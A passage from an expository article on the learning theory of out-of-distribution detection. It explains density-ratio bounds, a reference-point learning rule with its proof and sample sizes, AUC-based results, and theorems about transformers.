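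In Garov and Chaudhuri's second counterexample, the inputs are whole numbers. For some n and m, each number from 1 to n except m has ID probability 1/n, the numbers above n share the remaining 1/n, and every OOD input is m. The possible ID supports and the possible OOD supports each form a class of VC dimension 1. But a learner with fewer than n/2 examples cannot distinguish m from the many other numbers it has not seen, and n can be arbitrarily large. The density-ratio bound excludes this family for the same reason as before, since at most 2b values of m can have size 1/(2b) or more under μ.

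### The unseen classes must fill the rest

The lower limit also makes f positive everywhere in the support of μ, so ID or OOD inputs must occur in every region of positive size there. If the OOD inputs in the interval example were uniform between 0.8 and 1, f would be 0 between 0 and 0.2 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and no b would be large enough to satisfy the bound. The designer could remove these empty intervals from μ, but would have to know in advance where the unseen classes are.

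When ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, the unseen classes therefore occupy exactly the part of μ's support that the known classes do not, apart from regions of size 0. The ID distribution determines the OOD region but not how the OOD inputs are spread within it, and their density there can be anywhere between 2/b and 2b.

The density-ratio bound makes the uncertainty set narrower than it first appears. Suppose capital letters that look unlike any digit make up 40 per cent of μ, and b is 10. Then at least 2 × 0.4/10 = 8 per cent of the OOD inputs at every post office in the set must be such letters. An office that receives 6s to 9s but never a letter cannot belong to the same density-based space as an office that does receive letters. A guarantee for the space therefore covers offices that receive the same kinds of unseen input in different proportions, but not an office where some of those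 kinds are missing.

### How much room the known classes need

The bound also sets a minimum size for the known region. Half of the mixture's probability lies there, and no region's probability under the mixture can exceed b times its measure under μ. The known region must therefore have measure at least 1/(2b) under μ, and by the same argument so must the unseen region. With b = 10, each must cover at least 5 per cent of μ.

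If both kinds of input are uniform over their own regions, the smallest possible b is 1/(2s), where s is the size of the smaller region. In the interval example s is 0.4, which again gives 1.25. For a known region of a given size, no other pair of distributions allows a smaller b.

This requirement becomes severe in high dimensions. Let μ be uniform on a cube with side length 1, and let the known classes fill a smaller cube inside it with side length 0.5. In 20 dimensions, the smaller cube has a volume of 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth, so b is at least 2²⁰/2 = 524,288. The table gives the smallest possible b for this cube and for one with side length 0.9. The last row corresponds to images of 28 by 28 pixels, with one dimension for each pixel's brightness.

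| Dimensions | Smallest b, sides of 0.5 | Smallest b, sides of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 4.1 |
| 100 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | about 19,000 |
| 784 | about 5 × 10²³⁵ | about 4 × 10³⁵ |

The second column falls at first because in low dimensions the larger cube leaves too little room for the unseen classes. To keep b at 10 in 784 dimensions, the known cube would need sides of at least 0.996, so the known classes would have to use almost the full range of every pixel, which real digits do not. The error bound in the learning theorem grows roughly with the square of b, so for values like those in the last row the theorem still holds but its bound is uninformative.

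### Choosing the reference measure

These enormous values come from the choice of μ, which the definition does not specify. Fang and colleagues note only that a discrete μ leads to discrete distributions and ordinary volume to continuous ones. For images, volume in pixel space is a poor choice even apart from the values of b. Almost all of that space consists of arrays that look like static, so the lower limit would require static to make up nearly all of the volume where OOD inputs occur.

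One alternative is to work with features, the list of numbers that a trained network produces from an image. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) stresses that densities depend on the space in which one computes them, whether pixels, learned features or a simple transformation of either. It also proves that, if the OOD inputs are uniform, ranking inputs by their ID density alone is the best way to separate ID from OOD inputs. But inputs that are uniform in pixel space are generally not uniform in feature space. The density-ratio bound is a looser assumption than uniformity because it allows the OOD density to vary by a factor of up to b² within the unseen region.

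A change of space affects b only if the reference changes too. Suppose we replace each number x in the interval example by its square z. If we also carry μ over, so that every set of squares has the same size as the set of numbers it came from, all the ratios stay the same and b is still 1.25. If we instead use length on the z scale as the reference, squaring squeezes the numbers near 0 together, and the density there becomes about 0.833/(2√z). This grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no finite b exists.

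Networks also discard information, so several images may have the same features. If we carry μ over to the features, the new density is an average of the old densities of the merged images, so it still lies between 1/b and b. The smallest b therefore cannot increase. A network that gives every image the same features brings b down to 1, but it also merges the 7s with the 1s, so no classifier that uses its features can be free of errors. A good feature space has to lower b without creating overlap.

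The third option is to let μ be the distribution of a large pool of natural data, such as all the characters that a country's post offices scan. Suppose the digits 0 to 5 make up 5 per cent of the pool, and the known and unseen characters at one office are each distributed as they are in the pool. Then f is ½/0.05 = 10 for the known digits and ½/0.95, or about 0.53, for everything else, so b is 10 regardless of the number of pixels.

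An office's OOD inputs may also differ from the pool. Suppose half of the pool's other characters are digits and half are letters, but only a tenth of the office's OOD inputs are letters. For letters, f falls to a fifth of 0.53, or about 0.105. This requires b to be at least 9.5, so a bound of 10 is still enough. If only a twentieth are letters, the required b rises to 19. A symbol that never occurs in the pool has size 0 under μ, so the bound permits no OOD inputs of that kind. Using the pool avoids the problem of dimension, but the pool has to include every kind of input that might turn up.

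### Sets of distributions in other theories

In *distributionally robust optimisation*, the designer looks for the decision with the lowest worst-case risk over a set of distributions, often all those close to the one that generated the training data. The goal in a density-based space is similar under realizability, because the lowest risk in every domain is then 0 and the excess risk equals the risk. However, the domains must be close to μ rather than to the training distribution, so the OOD inputs may be as far from the training data as μ's support allows.

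Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, extends PAC learning to *credal sets*, which are convex sets of probability distributions, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. The training data come from one distribution in the set, and the learned classifier should have a low risk under the worst one. Cuzzolin considers two versions of realizability. In the weaker version, some classifier has zero risk under at least one distribution in the set. The training data may come from a different distribution, so even the best classifier may make training errors, and the standard proof for finite classes fails. In the stronger version, every distribution has its own error-free classifier, so some classifier makes no training errors. This does not show that the classifier performs well on the other distributions,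 and Cuzzolin only sketches a proof.

The stronger version resembles the realizability assumption of Fang and colleagues, but it is hard to combine with convexity. Suppose the known inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.6 in one domain and between 0.4 and 0.8 in another, and unseen inputs fill the rest in each case. The average of the two domains still satisfies the density-ratio bound, because averaging two densities between 1/b and b gives a density in the same range. But in the averaged domain the input 0.3 is sometimes known and sometimes unseen, so no classifier avoids errors. A density-based space with realizability can contain both domains only if it leaves out their average.

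A credal set also has to be constructed. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana et al., 2024) infers it from several training sets that may have different distributions, and derives risk bounds for finite hypothesis classes, with and without realizability, and for infinite ones. But if a class appears in none of those training sets, the data don't indicate where it might lie. In a density-based space, the designer supplies this information by choosing μ.

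## How does a learner succeed under the bound?

Once the designer has chosen μ, a single learning rule works for every domain in a density-based space, provided that H contains an error-free classifier for each domain. The rule uses only the training sample and random points from μ, and needs no examples of unseen classes.

### The theorem

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is learnable in a density-based space under three conditions:

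- μ has a finite total size.
- For every domain in the space, some classifier in H has zero risk (realizability).
- H has a finite Natarajan dimension.

Fang and colleagues had already included this result in their 2022 conference paper. The theorem bounds the expected excess risk after n training examples by a constant times 1/√(n^(1−θ)), for any θ strictly between 0 and 1. When θ is small, this bound shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n. With θ = 0.1, halving it takes about 4.7 times as many examples, compared with 4 times for 1/√n.

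The exponent θ absorbs the logarithm in standard sampling bounds. These bounds shrink like √(ln n/n), which is at most 1/√(eθ) times 1/√(n^(1−θ)). The multiplier 1/√(eθ) is about 1.9 for θ = 0.1 and 6.1 for θ = 0.01, so a smaller θ gives a faster rate but a larger constant.

Realizability ensures that H contains the right pattern of accepting and rejecting. The limited richness of H, an obstacle in the separate space, makes it possible here to find that pattern from a finite sample.

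### The rule

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw m random points from μ, called *reference points*. Fang and colleagues take m equal to n.
2. Discard every classifier in H that makes an error on the training sample.
3. Of the classifiers that remain, return one that labels the most reference points "unknown".

Suppose μ is the pool of all characters that a country's post offices scan. One classifier labels the digits 0 to 5 correctly but calls every 7 a "1". Another is identical except that it calls every 7 "unknown". Both pass step 2 because the training sample contains no 7s. Step 3 then favors the second classifier, which rejects more reference points because the pool contains 7s. A classifier that also rejected the 1s would reject even more reference points, but step 2 eliminates it because the training sample contains 1s.

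The designer must be able to sample from μ but does not need to know b, α or the domain. The reference points need no labels. Some of them are ordinary 1s, and the rule allows a classifier to accept them.

In the three-step rule, a single training example overrides any number of reference points. A simpler method would add the reference points to the training data with the label "unknown" and minimise the total number of errors. With equal numbers of training examples and reference points, this method fails wherever the ID density is below 1, because reference points outnumber training examples there and a flexible classifier would reject the whole area. If b is 10, the ID density can be as low as 0.2, which means five reference points for every training example.

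Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, study the same rule for a single known class and call it *pessimistic empirical risk minimisation*. The rule formalises practical methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples. In medical genetics, the positive examples may be genes that laboratories have confirmed as causes of a disease, and the unlabelled examples may come from the list of all known genes.

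### A run on intervals

Take the earlier example in which μ is length between 0 and 1, the ID inputs are uniform between 0.2 and 0.6, and the OOD inputs are uniform over the rest. There is one known class, and each classifier in H accepts an interval and rejects everything else. Suppose the draws are:

- training examples: 0.23, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55
- reference points: 0.04, 0.13, 0.19, 0.28, 0.36, 0.44, 0.58, 0.67, 0.81, 0.93

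An interval remains after step 2 if it contains everything from 0.23 to 0.55. Any such interval contains the reference points 0.28, 0.36 and 0.44, so it can reject at most seven of the ten. The intervals that reject seven start between 0.19 and 0.23 and end between 0.55 and 0.58. The learner doesn't choose the true interval, because it also contains 0.58 and so rejects only six.

The narrowest winning interval, from 0.23 to 0.55, leaves out 0.08 of the known region, so its ID risk is 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2. Its OOD risk is 0. The widest winning interval runs from just above 0.19 to just below 0.58. Its ID risk is 0.05, but it accepts a strip of width 0.01 below 0.2, so its OOD risk is 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017.

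Larger samples shrink both errors. With n training examples, the narrowest surviving interval has an expected ID risk of 2/(n + 1). Every other surviving interval contains it, so none has a higher ID risk. On each side, a winning interval can extend past the true one only as far as the next of the m reference points, which is on average less than 1/(m + 1) away. The expected OOD risk is therefore below 3.4/(m + 1). With 199 training examples and 199 reference points, the expected ID risk is at most 0.01 and the expected OOD risk is below 0.017.

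### The proof

The general argument has the same structure. Under 0-1 loss, let g be an error-free classifier for the domain, A the region that g accepts, and Â the region that the returned classifier accepts. As before, the ID density is at least 2/b in A, and the OOD density is at most 2b outside A.

**Known inputs that the classifier rejects.** With enough training examples, every classifier that survives step 2 has an ID risk of at most ε, with high probability. For a finite class, this is the calculation that gave 231 examples earlier. It covers all the surviving classifiers at once, so step 3 can choose any of them without raising the ID risk above ε. The region A∖Â, which g accepts and the returned classifier rejects, therefore contains at most a share ε of the ID inputs. Their density there is at least 2/b, so

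μ(A∖Â) ≤ bε/2.

**The size of the accepted region.** The classifier g makes no errors on the training sample, so it survives step 2 and competes in step 3. The returned classifier rejects at least as many reference points as g, and so accepts at most as many. If the reference points represented μ perfectly, Â could not be larger than A. Let γ be the sampling error, so that μ(Â) ≤ μ(A) + γ. Then

μ(Â∖A) = μ(Â) − μ(A) + μ(A∖Â) ≤ γ + bε/2.

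The returned classifier can wrongly accept a region at most about as large as the one it wrongly rejects, whose size the training sample has limited.

**Unseen inputs that the classifier accepts.** All these inputs lie in Â∖A, where the OOD density is at most 2b. The OOD risk is therefore at most

2b(γ + bε/2) = b²ε + 2bγ.

For every α, the α-risk is therefore at most the larger of ε and b²ε + 2bγ. Under realizability, the same bound applies to the excess risk. More training examples reduce ε, and more reference points reduce γ.

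With b = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, the OOD risk is at most 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. With b = 10 and the same errors, the bound is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is vacuous because risk under 0-1 loss never exceeds 1.

For infinite classes, a finite Natarajan dimension replaces the assumption that |H| is finite. By Natarajan's lemma, a class of dimension d can label m points in at most m^d · (K + 1)^(2d) ways. With seven labels, d = 2 and m = 1,000, this is about 2.4 billion, compared with 7^1,000 for an unrestricted class. Standard arguments then replace ln|H| with the logarithm of this count, and that logarithm grows only like d · ln m. The same count also limits the number of accept-or-reject patterns, so assuming a finite Natarajan dimension controls both ε and γ.

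The result also extends to other losses that are zero for correct labels and positive for wrong ones. Because the set of labels is finite, there is a number M such that every wrong label has a loss between 1/M and M. A classifier is error-free under such a loss exactly when it is error-free under 0-1 loss, so the rule needs no change. The bounds grow by at most a factor of M.

### The constant in the paper

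This is a simplified form of the argument by Fang and colleagues, who work with expected risks throughout. In their proof, both sampling errors are at most C_θ/√(n^(1−θ)), where C_θ does not depend on the domain. They arrive at an OOD risk of at most

(6b² + 2b) · C_θ/√(n^(1−θ)).

Substituting the same errors for ε and γ in the simplified bound gives a factor of b² + 2b instead of 6b² + 2b. The two factors are 8 and 28 at b = 2, and 120 and 620 at b = 10.

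The difference has two causes. Fang and colleagues bound the size of the wrongly rejected region by 2b times the ID error, although their density limit justifies the smaller factor b/2, and this adds 3b². They also bound how far the size of the smallest accepted region among the surviving classifiers can fall below μ(A), which adds another 2b². The proof only requires that this size not exceed μ(A), which is true because g survives. OOD detection is learnable either way, and both versions grow with the square of b.

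### How many examples this takes

The rate in the theorem depends on ε and γ in the same way, but the two shrink at different speeds. Under realizability, ε shrinks almost like 1/n. The sampling error γ shrinks like 1/√m in the standard analysis, but the designer can make m as large as needed by drawing more reference points, which need no labels.

Suppose H contains 1,000 classifiers and the goal is an OOD risk of at most 0.06, with a failure probability of 0.01 split evenly between the training and reference samples. If 0.04 of the risk is allotted to b²ε and 0.02 to 2bγ, the training sample must contain ln(1,000/0.005)/ε examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a proportion in a random sample strays from the true proportion, gives 2 · ln(1,001/0.005)/γ² reference points.

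| b | Largest ε allowed | Training examples | Largest γ allowed | Reference points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | about 1,200 | 0.005 | about 980,000 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | about 31,000 | 0.001 | about 24 million |
| 100 | 0.000004 | about 3.1 million | 0.0001 | about 2.4 billion |

Both sample sizes grow with the square of b. The published bound grows with b² but shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so the number of training examples it requires grows at least like b⁴. Going from b = 2 to b = 10 multiplies that number by at least 490, compared with 25 in the table.

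Lee and colleagues show that even the reference sample can be much smaller. The regions A and Â overlap almost entirely, and reference points in the overlap count equally for both, so only the small regions where they differ matter. The share of points that falls in a small region varies less by chance. For a region of size p, the typical fluctuation is about √(p/m) rather than √(1/m).

Using this observation, they prove that about V/ε points of each kind, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for an error of at most 44b²ε on the equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs, where V is the VC dimension. They write σ for 1/b. The OOD risk is at most twice the error on the mixture. For one known class, this improves the rate from about 1/√n to about 1/n, but the factor b² remains.

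### Why the factor is b²

A tighter proof could not remove the factor b². Suppose b = 2 and the known and unseen regions each have size 0.5, so both densities must lie between 1 and 4 in their own regions. The ID density is 1 on a strip of size 0.01 in the known region, and the OOD density is 4 on a strip of size 0.01 in the unseen region. Each distribution spreads its remaining inputs evenly over the rest of its region, where its density is close to 2.

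Let H contain the error-free classifier g and a classifier h that swaps the strips, rejecting the known one and accepting the unseen one. Both accept a region of size exactly 0.5, so even infinitely many reference points cannot distinguish them. If the training examples all miss the known strip, h remains after step 2 and the rule may return it. Its ID risk is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and its OOD risk is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, which is exactly b²ε with γ = 0. If the unseen strip were slightly narrower than the known one, the rule would choose h over g.

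For general b, a strip of size s can contain as little as a fraction 2s/b of the ID inputs or as much as a fraction 2bs of the OOD inputs. The second fraction is b² times the first. One factor of b arises because ID inputs may be rare in the strip, so the training sample easily misses them. The other arises because OOD inputs may be common in a strip of the same size.

No other rule that must choose between g and h can avoid this. In a second domain, h is correct, the strip that h accepts contains 1 per cent of the ID inputs, and the strip that it rejects contains 4 per cent of the OOD inputs. If the training examples miss both strips, the learner cannot tell the two domains apart. With 100 examples, this happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Whichever classifier the learner then favours, its expected OOD risk in one of the two domains is at least 0.37 × 0.04/2, or about 0.007.

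The same construction with strips that contain 1/n of the ID inputs gives a lower bound of about 0.18 · b²/n when n is much larger than b². A learner that must return a member of H therefore cannot improve on the dependence on b and n in the theorem by Lee and colleagues, apart from constants and logarithms. A learner without this restriction could reject both strips, which would give an OOD risk of 0 and an ID risk of 0.01.

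### Fixed or random reference points

The definition of learnability treats an algorithm as a fixed function from training samples to classifiers. A rule that draws fresh reference points each time is random, so it does not strictly meet this definition. To solve this, Fang and colleagues prove that a good set of reference points exists for every n, though they do not construct it, and their algorithm uses that set every time.

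The theorem is more practical than a bare existence result. It bounds the OOD risk in the worst domain of the space, averaged over random draws of the reference points. Some draw must be at least as good as the average, so a good set exists. Because the bound covers the worst domain, a good draw works for all domains at once, and the designer can make it before any post office opens.

A designer who draws the reference points at random can also bound the probability of a bad draw. By Markov's inequality, the worst-case OOD risk exceeds ten times the average bound with probability at most 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound on this probability, and the sample sizes in the table already account for random reference points.

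### What the proof uses

The density-ratio bound imposes four limits: an upper and a lower limit on the density of each kind of input. The proof uses only two of them. It needs a lower limit on the ID density in the region that g accepts, and an upper limit on the OOD density outside that region. If the ID density is at least p and the OOD density is at most q, the same three steps give an OOD risk of at most

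qγ + (q/p) · ε.

Setting p = 2/b and q = 2b recovers the earlier bound. But p and q can be far more favourable than b suggests.

The unseen classes therefore need not fill the rest of the space. Suppose the OOD inputs in the interval example occur only between 0.8 and 1. No finite b covers this case, but p is 2.5 and q is 5, so the OOD risk is at most 5γ + 2ε.

The same is true of the post office that receives 6s to 9s but never a letter. Suppose again that the digits 0 to 5 make up 5 per cent of the pool, and the rest is half digits and half letters. If the office's known and unseen digits are each distributed as in the pool, then p is 1/0.05 = 20 and q is 1/0.475, about 2.1. The OOD risk is at most 2.1γ + 0.11ε, even though this office violates the density-ratio bound for every b. So although the definition of the space requires every kind of unseen input to turn up, the learning rule does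 not depend on that requirement.

Concentrated ID inputs do no harm either. When the known classes filled a cube with sides of 0.5 in 20 dimensions, b had to be at least 524,288 because the ID density was about a million. But a high ID density only makes p larger. If the OOD inputs are uniform over the rest of the space, q is about 1, and the OOD risk is at most about γ + ε/1,000,000. The large b describes the worst domain that the bound would allow, which is much harder than this one.

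The difficulty returns when the *unseen* inputs are concentrated. If they fill another cube of the same size, q is also about a million, and the bound is roughly 1,000,000 · γ + ε. The training sample can stay small, but γ must be far below one millionth. Only about one reference point in a million lands in the unseen cube, and without such points nothing in the data leads the rule to reject inputs there. In 784 dimensions the proportion is one in 10²³⁶. The choice of μ therefore matters mainly because it determines whether reference points reach the places where unseen inputs occur.

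### Doing without the lower limit

The remaining lower limit applies to the whole region that g accepts, including any part where no inputs of either kind occur. This is not a problem if H contains an error-free classifier that accepts only well-populated regions, but some choices of H contain no such classifier.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which each classifier accepts all numbers on one side of a cut. The reference measure is uniform between −2 and 2, and the ID inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. In one domain, the OOD inputs lie between −2 and −1, so accepting everything above −1 produces no errors. In the other, they lie between 1 and 2, so accepting everything below 1 produces no errors. Both domains satisfy the upper limit on density.

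The training data are the same in both domains, and the two classifiers each accept three quarters of μ. Any classifier in H that accepts nearly all the ID inputs also accepts all or nearly all of one outer interval, so it misses nearly every OOD input in one of the domains. Neither more data nor any other rule that returns a member of H helps.

The interval from −1 to 1 would be correct in both domains. Although H does not contain this interval, Lee and colleagues obtain it by repeating the rule. Suppose the first round returns the classifier that accepts everything above −1. They delete the reference points that it rejects, which leaves those between −1 and 2, and run the rule again with the same training examples. The second round returns the classifier that accepts everything below 1, because it rejects a third of the remaining points while the first classifier rejects none. The final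 classifier accepts an input only if both of these classifiers accept it.

In general, the learner runs about b/ε rounds, or 200 when b = 2 and ε = 0.01, and accepts only inputs that every round's classifier accepts. Each round deletes some reference points, and no round deletes more than the one before, because any classifier that could delete more was already available earlier. So the last round deletes at most 1/200 of the original points. The error-free classifier g was also available in that round and could not have deleted more, so at most 0.5 per cent of the reference points are outside A and still present when the last round begins. Apart from sampling error, the upper limit then implies that the final classifier accepts at most 2b × 0.005 = 2 per cent of the OOD inputs.

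The method needs a larger training sample because wrongly rejected ID inputs accumulate over the rounds. Each round must therefore have an ID risk of only about (ε/b)², or 0.000025 here, which adds up to 0.005 over 200 rounds. It needs about V · b²/ε² examples, whereas V · b²/ε are enough when both limits hold, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, that is 100 times as many. Lee and colleagues leave open whether so many are necessary, since their best lower bound grows only like V/ε.

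Their method also works for densities with no upper limit, as long as small regions cannot contain too much probability. For some q ≥ 1 (a new use of the letter), a region of size s may contain up to b · s^(1/q) of the mixture. Setting q = 1 gives the usual upper limit. With b = 2, a region of size 0.0001 may contain 0.02 per cent of the mixture when q = 1 and 2 per cent when q = 2. The number of examples grows like V · (b/ε)^(2q), so at b = 2 and ε = 0.01, moving from q = 1 to q = 2 multiplies it by 40,000.

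## Do the results extend to ranking scores and to transformers?

Most practical detectors return a score instead of the label "unknown", often the largest probability the network gives to any known class. The user sets a threshold and rejects every input that scores below it. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, so researchers usually judge the score itself by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

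### What AUC measures

Let r be a score function (no longer the density ratio) that should be higher for ID inputs. Its AUC is the probability that a random ID input x scores above a random OOD input x′, with ties counting half:

AUC(r) = P(r(x) > r(x′)) + ½ · P(r(x) = r(x′)).

Suppose three known digits score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unseen digits score 0.6 and 0.4. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, one is in the wrong order and one is a tie, so the AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A score that ranks every ID input above every OOD input has an AUC of 1, and one that ignores its input has an AUC of 0.5. The share α of unseen digits does not affect the AUC, because each pair contains one input of each kind.

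A classifier can label every input correctly while a score computed from its probabilities ranks the inputs badly. Suppose a network gives a smudged 3 the probabilities 0.4 for "3", 0.3 for "5" and 0.3 for "unknown". It gives a clear 7, which is not a known class, the probabilities 0.45 for "1" and 0.55 for "unknown". The most probable label is right both times, but the largest known-class probability is higher for the 7. If these are the only two images, the classifier has an accuracy of 100 per cent and this score has an AUC of 0. Using one minus the probability of "unknown" as the score would give an AUC of 1.

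A perfect ranking doesn't guarantee good classification either. If all known digits score between 0.2 and 0.3 and all unseen ones score below 0.1, the AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects everything. AUC also doesn't measure whether the classifier confuses a 3 with a 5.

### A learning theorem for scores

The 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues extends the earlier theory, which covered only risk, to AUC. The learner picks a score function from a fixed class R. OOD detection is learnable under AUC if a single algorithm's expected AUC approaches the best AUC achievable in R, at the same rate for every domain in the uncertainty set.

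In a density-based space, they prove this under five conditions:

- μ has a finite total size.
- For every domain, some score function in R has an AUC of 1 (*AUC realizability*).
- For every input, some function in R scores it strictly below all other inputs.
- For every value that a function in R can take, R contains the constant function with that value.
- The comparisons "r₁(x) > r₂(x′)", for all r₁ and r₂ in R, form a class of finite VC dimension.

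The last two conditions limit how rich a class of accept-or-reject rules the scores can produce. Setting r₂ to a constant t turns a comparison into the rule "accept x if its score exceeds t", so these rules also have a finite VC dimension. The proof does not use the third condition, but it matters for an impossibility theorem below.

The learning rule is almost the same as before. The learner chooses a score function r and a threshold t so that as many reference points as possible, but no training examples, score at or below t. It then returns r.

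In the earlier run on intervals, the known inputs lay between 0.2 and 0.6. Let R contain the scores −|x − c|, which fall with distance from a centre c. With the same five training examples and ten reference points, one winning choice is c = 0.39 and t = −0.165. This accepts everything between 0.225 and 0.555 and rejects seven reference points, the most possible. This classifier has an ID risk of 0.175, but the score without the threshold has an AUC of about 0.999 because it misorders only a few inputs near the edges of the known region. Every other winning centre gives an AUC above 0.99.

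The proof reuses the argument for risk. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds of input, at least up to an arbitrarily small error, so an essentially error-free accept-or-reject rule is available. The density-ratio bound then limits two shares: the share u of ID inputs that score at or below t, and the share v of OOD inputs that score above it. Any pair with its ID input above t and its OOD input at or below t is in the right order, so

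AUC(r) ≥ (1 − u)(1 − v).

For b = 2, the earlier bounds of u ≤ 0.01 and v ≤ 0.06 give an AUC of at least 0.93. The gap between the AUC and 1 shrinks at the same rate as the risk bound, and its constant again grows with b².

The impossibility results also have counterparts under AUC. In the set of all domains, no algorithm succeeds if R contains two functions that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. In the separate space, where the supports of D_in and D_out are disjoint, no algorithm succeeds if the third condition holds, the VC dimension d is finite, and the number of possible inputs exceeds a limit of order d · ln d.

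### Why the AUC results run only one way

Fang and colleagues prove that, for neural networks with one known class, learnability under risk in a density-based space is equivalent to realizability, given a mild technical condition. Under AUC, they prove only that realizability implies learnability, and that learnability implies an AUC version of the linear condition. For a fixed ID distribution, this condition requires the best AUC against a mixture of two OOD distributions to equal the weighted average of the best AUCs against each.

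Suppose half of the known digits are round loops and half are upright strokes. At one post office, every unseen input is a letter O that looks like a loop, and at another, every unseen input is a lower-case l that looks like a stroke. The best score for the first office ranks strokes above loops and has an AUC of 0.75, since half the pairs are in the right order and half are ties. The reverse ranking is best for the second office, with the same AUC. No score has an AUC above 0.5 against an equal mixture of Os and ls, so the condition fails. Any score's AUCs at the two offices add up to 1. Since the training data are the same at both, an algorithm falls short of the best AUC by at least 0.25 at one of them.

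If the designer knows that only the first office matters, the algorithm can always rank strokes above loops and get the best possible AUC. Under risk, every algorithm would fail in the same office, because the right label for a loop depends on the unknown α. If μ gives loops and strokes equal size, this office satisfies the density-ratio bound with b = 2. OOD detection there is learnable under AUC but not realizable, so the converse of the first implication is false.

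The second has none either. Suppose loops make up slightly more than half of the known digits at every office that receives Os, and slightly less than half at every office that receives ls. Each ID distribution is now paired with only one OOD distribution, so the AUC linear condition holds automatically. But if the shares can be arbitrarily close to half, no fixed sample size is enough to distinguish the two kinds of office, and the shortfall of about 0.25 remains. A bound of b = 2.5 allows shares up to ten percentage points from half.

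Fang and colleagues say the equivalence is missing because their necessary condition is too weak, and they call for a stronger one. A stronger condition could make the second implication hold, but the example of the office with only Os shows that realizability would still not be necessary. In the separate space, Fang and colleagues do show that learnability under AUC is equivalent to AUC realizability when there are finitely many inputs and the third condition holds.

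### What changes with transformers

In *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2026) apply the theory of risk to transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or image patches. Each layer combines information across the pieces (attention), then processes each piece separately (the feed-forward step). Their hypothesis class consists of transformers with a final classifier that can output "unknown", either directly or when a score falls below a threshold.

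| Uncertainty set | Result for transformers |
|---|---|
| All domains | not learnable |
| Separate space | learnable exactly when there are finitely many possible inputs |
| One ID and one OOD distribution, in all proportions | not learnable with overlap; otherwise treated as part of the separate space |
| Finitely many ID distributions | not learnable with overlap; no new theorem otherwise |
| Density-based space | not learnable with overlap; otherwise the existing theorems carry over |

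For density-based spaces, Zhou and colleagues offer only a brief remark that the existing proofs work for any hypothesis class with finite Natarajan dimension. Transformers of any fixed size meet this condition, but the class of transformers of all sizes does not, because it can fit any labelling of any finite set of inputs. The other assumptions still apply, so the designer needs a suitable μ, and some transformer of the chosen size must make no errors in each domain.

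The main new theorem concerns the separate space. It assumes that the loss for giving a known digit the wrong known label is no greater than the loss for rejecting it, which is true of 0-1 loss. A transformer of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, and when the input space is infinite it can accept infinitely many inputs, so the earlier impossibility theorem applies. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unlimited size might remove this obstacle. Garov and Chaudhuri's argument with 3N inputs shows that it cannot do so for guarantees with a fixed sample size, because the argument holds even when the hypothesis class contains every classifier.

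If there are finitely many inputs, a large enough transformer can reproduce every possible labelling. Learnability then follows from the result for finite input spaces, whose simplest case uses an algorithm that accepts only inputs from the training sample. The theorem therefore shows that some algorithm succeeds, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does.

### How large the transformer must be

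The theorem gives two sufficient architectures, one with narrow layers and a depth that grows exponentially with the number of input values, and one with only two very wide layers. For 28 by 28 pixel images of digits, split into 49 patches of 16 pixels, with six known classes, the formula for the wide architecture requires 7 × 98 × 1,569, or about 1.08 million, numbers to represent each patch.

For smaller two-layer transformers, Zhou and colleagues derive a lower bound on what they call the probability of learnability:

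P ≥ (1 − η)^((K+1)^(|X|+1)).

Here |X| is the number of possible inputs, and η is an approximation error of order 1/k^s + (k/w)^β. In this expression, k is the size of the attention head, w is the width of the feed-forward step, and s and β are positive constants. Both k and w/k must grow to make η small.

The paper defines P as a ratio of two volumes, both of which are zero when there are only finitely many inputs. The proof shows more clearly that the bound measures whether transformers of this size can reproduce every labelling. There are (K+1)^|X| labellings, and the network must get K + 1 outputs right for each, which explains the exponent.

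The exponent makes the bound very weak. With six known classes and only ten possible images, the exponent is 7¹¹, or about 2 billion, so guaranteeing P ≥ 0.9 requires η below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, |X| is about 10²³⁶, so the formula gives no useful information about the size of a real model.

A lower bound on reliability that rises with model size does not show that reliability itself rises, so it does not establish Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that "large models are guaranteed to gain superior reliability". A larger class is more likely to contain an error-free classifier, but its Natarajan dimension may be higher, which would raise the number of training examples that the theorem requires under the density-ratio bound.

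### From the theory to a training method

Zhou and colleagues also test ordinary training. They generate two known classes and one unseen class as separate clouds of points in the plane, then train transformers of many depths on the known classes. Most classify the known points accurately but label points from the unseen class as known. Networks with 60 and 400 layers happen to reject the unseen class, so a lack of capacity alone does not explain why the others fail.

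Their remedy, GROD (Generate Rounded OOD Data), adds a loss term and synthetic outliers. Zhou and Wang (2024), in *GROD*, presented an earlier version at a workshop. The total loss is

L = (1 − γ) · L₁ + γ · L₂,

where L₁ is the usual cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. L₂ adds up the probabilities of all known classes and applies cross-entropy to the choice between "known" and "unknown". If a network gives the right digit a probability of 0.6, L₁ is 0.51 however it divides the other 0.4. But L₂ is 0.11 if "unknown" receives 0.1, and 0.36 if it receives 0.3.

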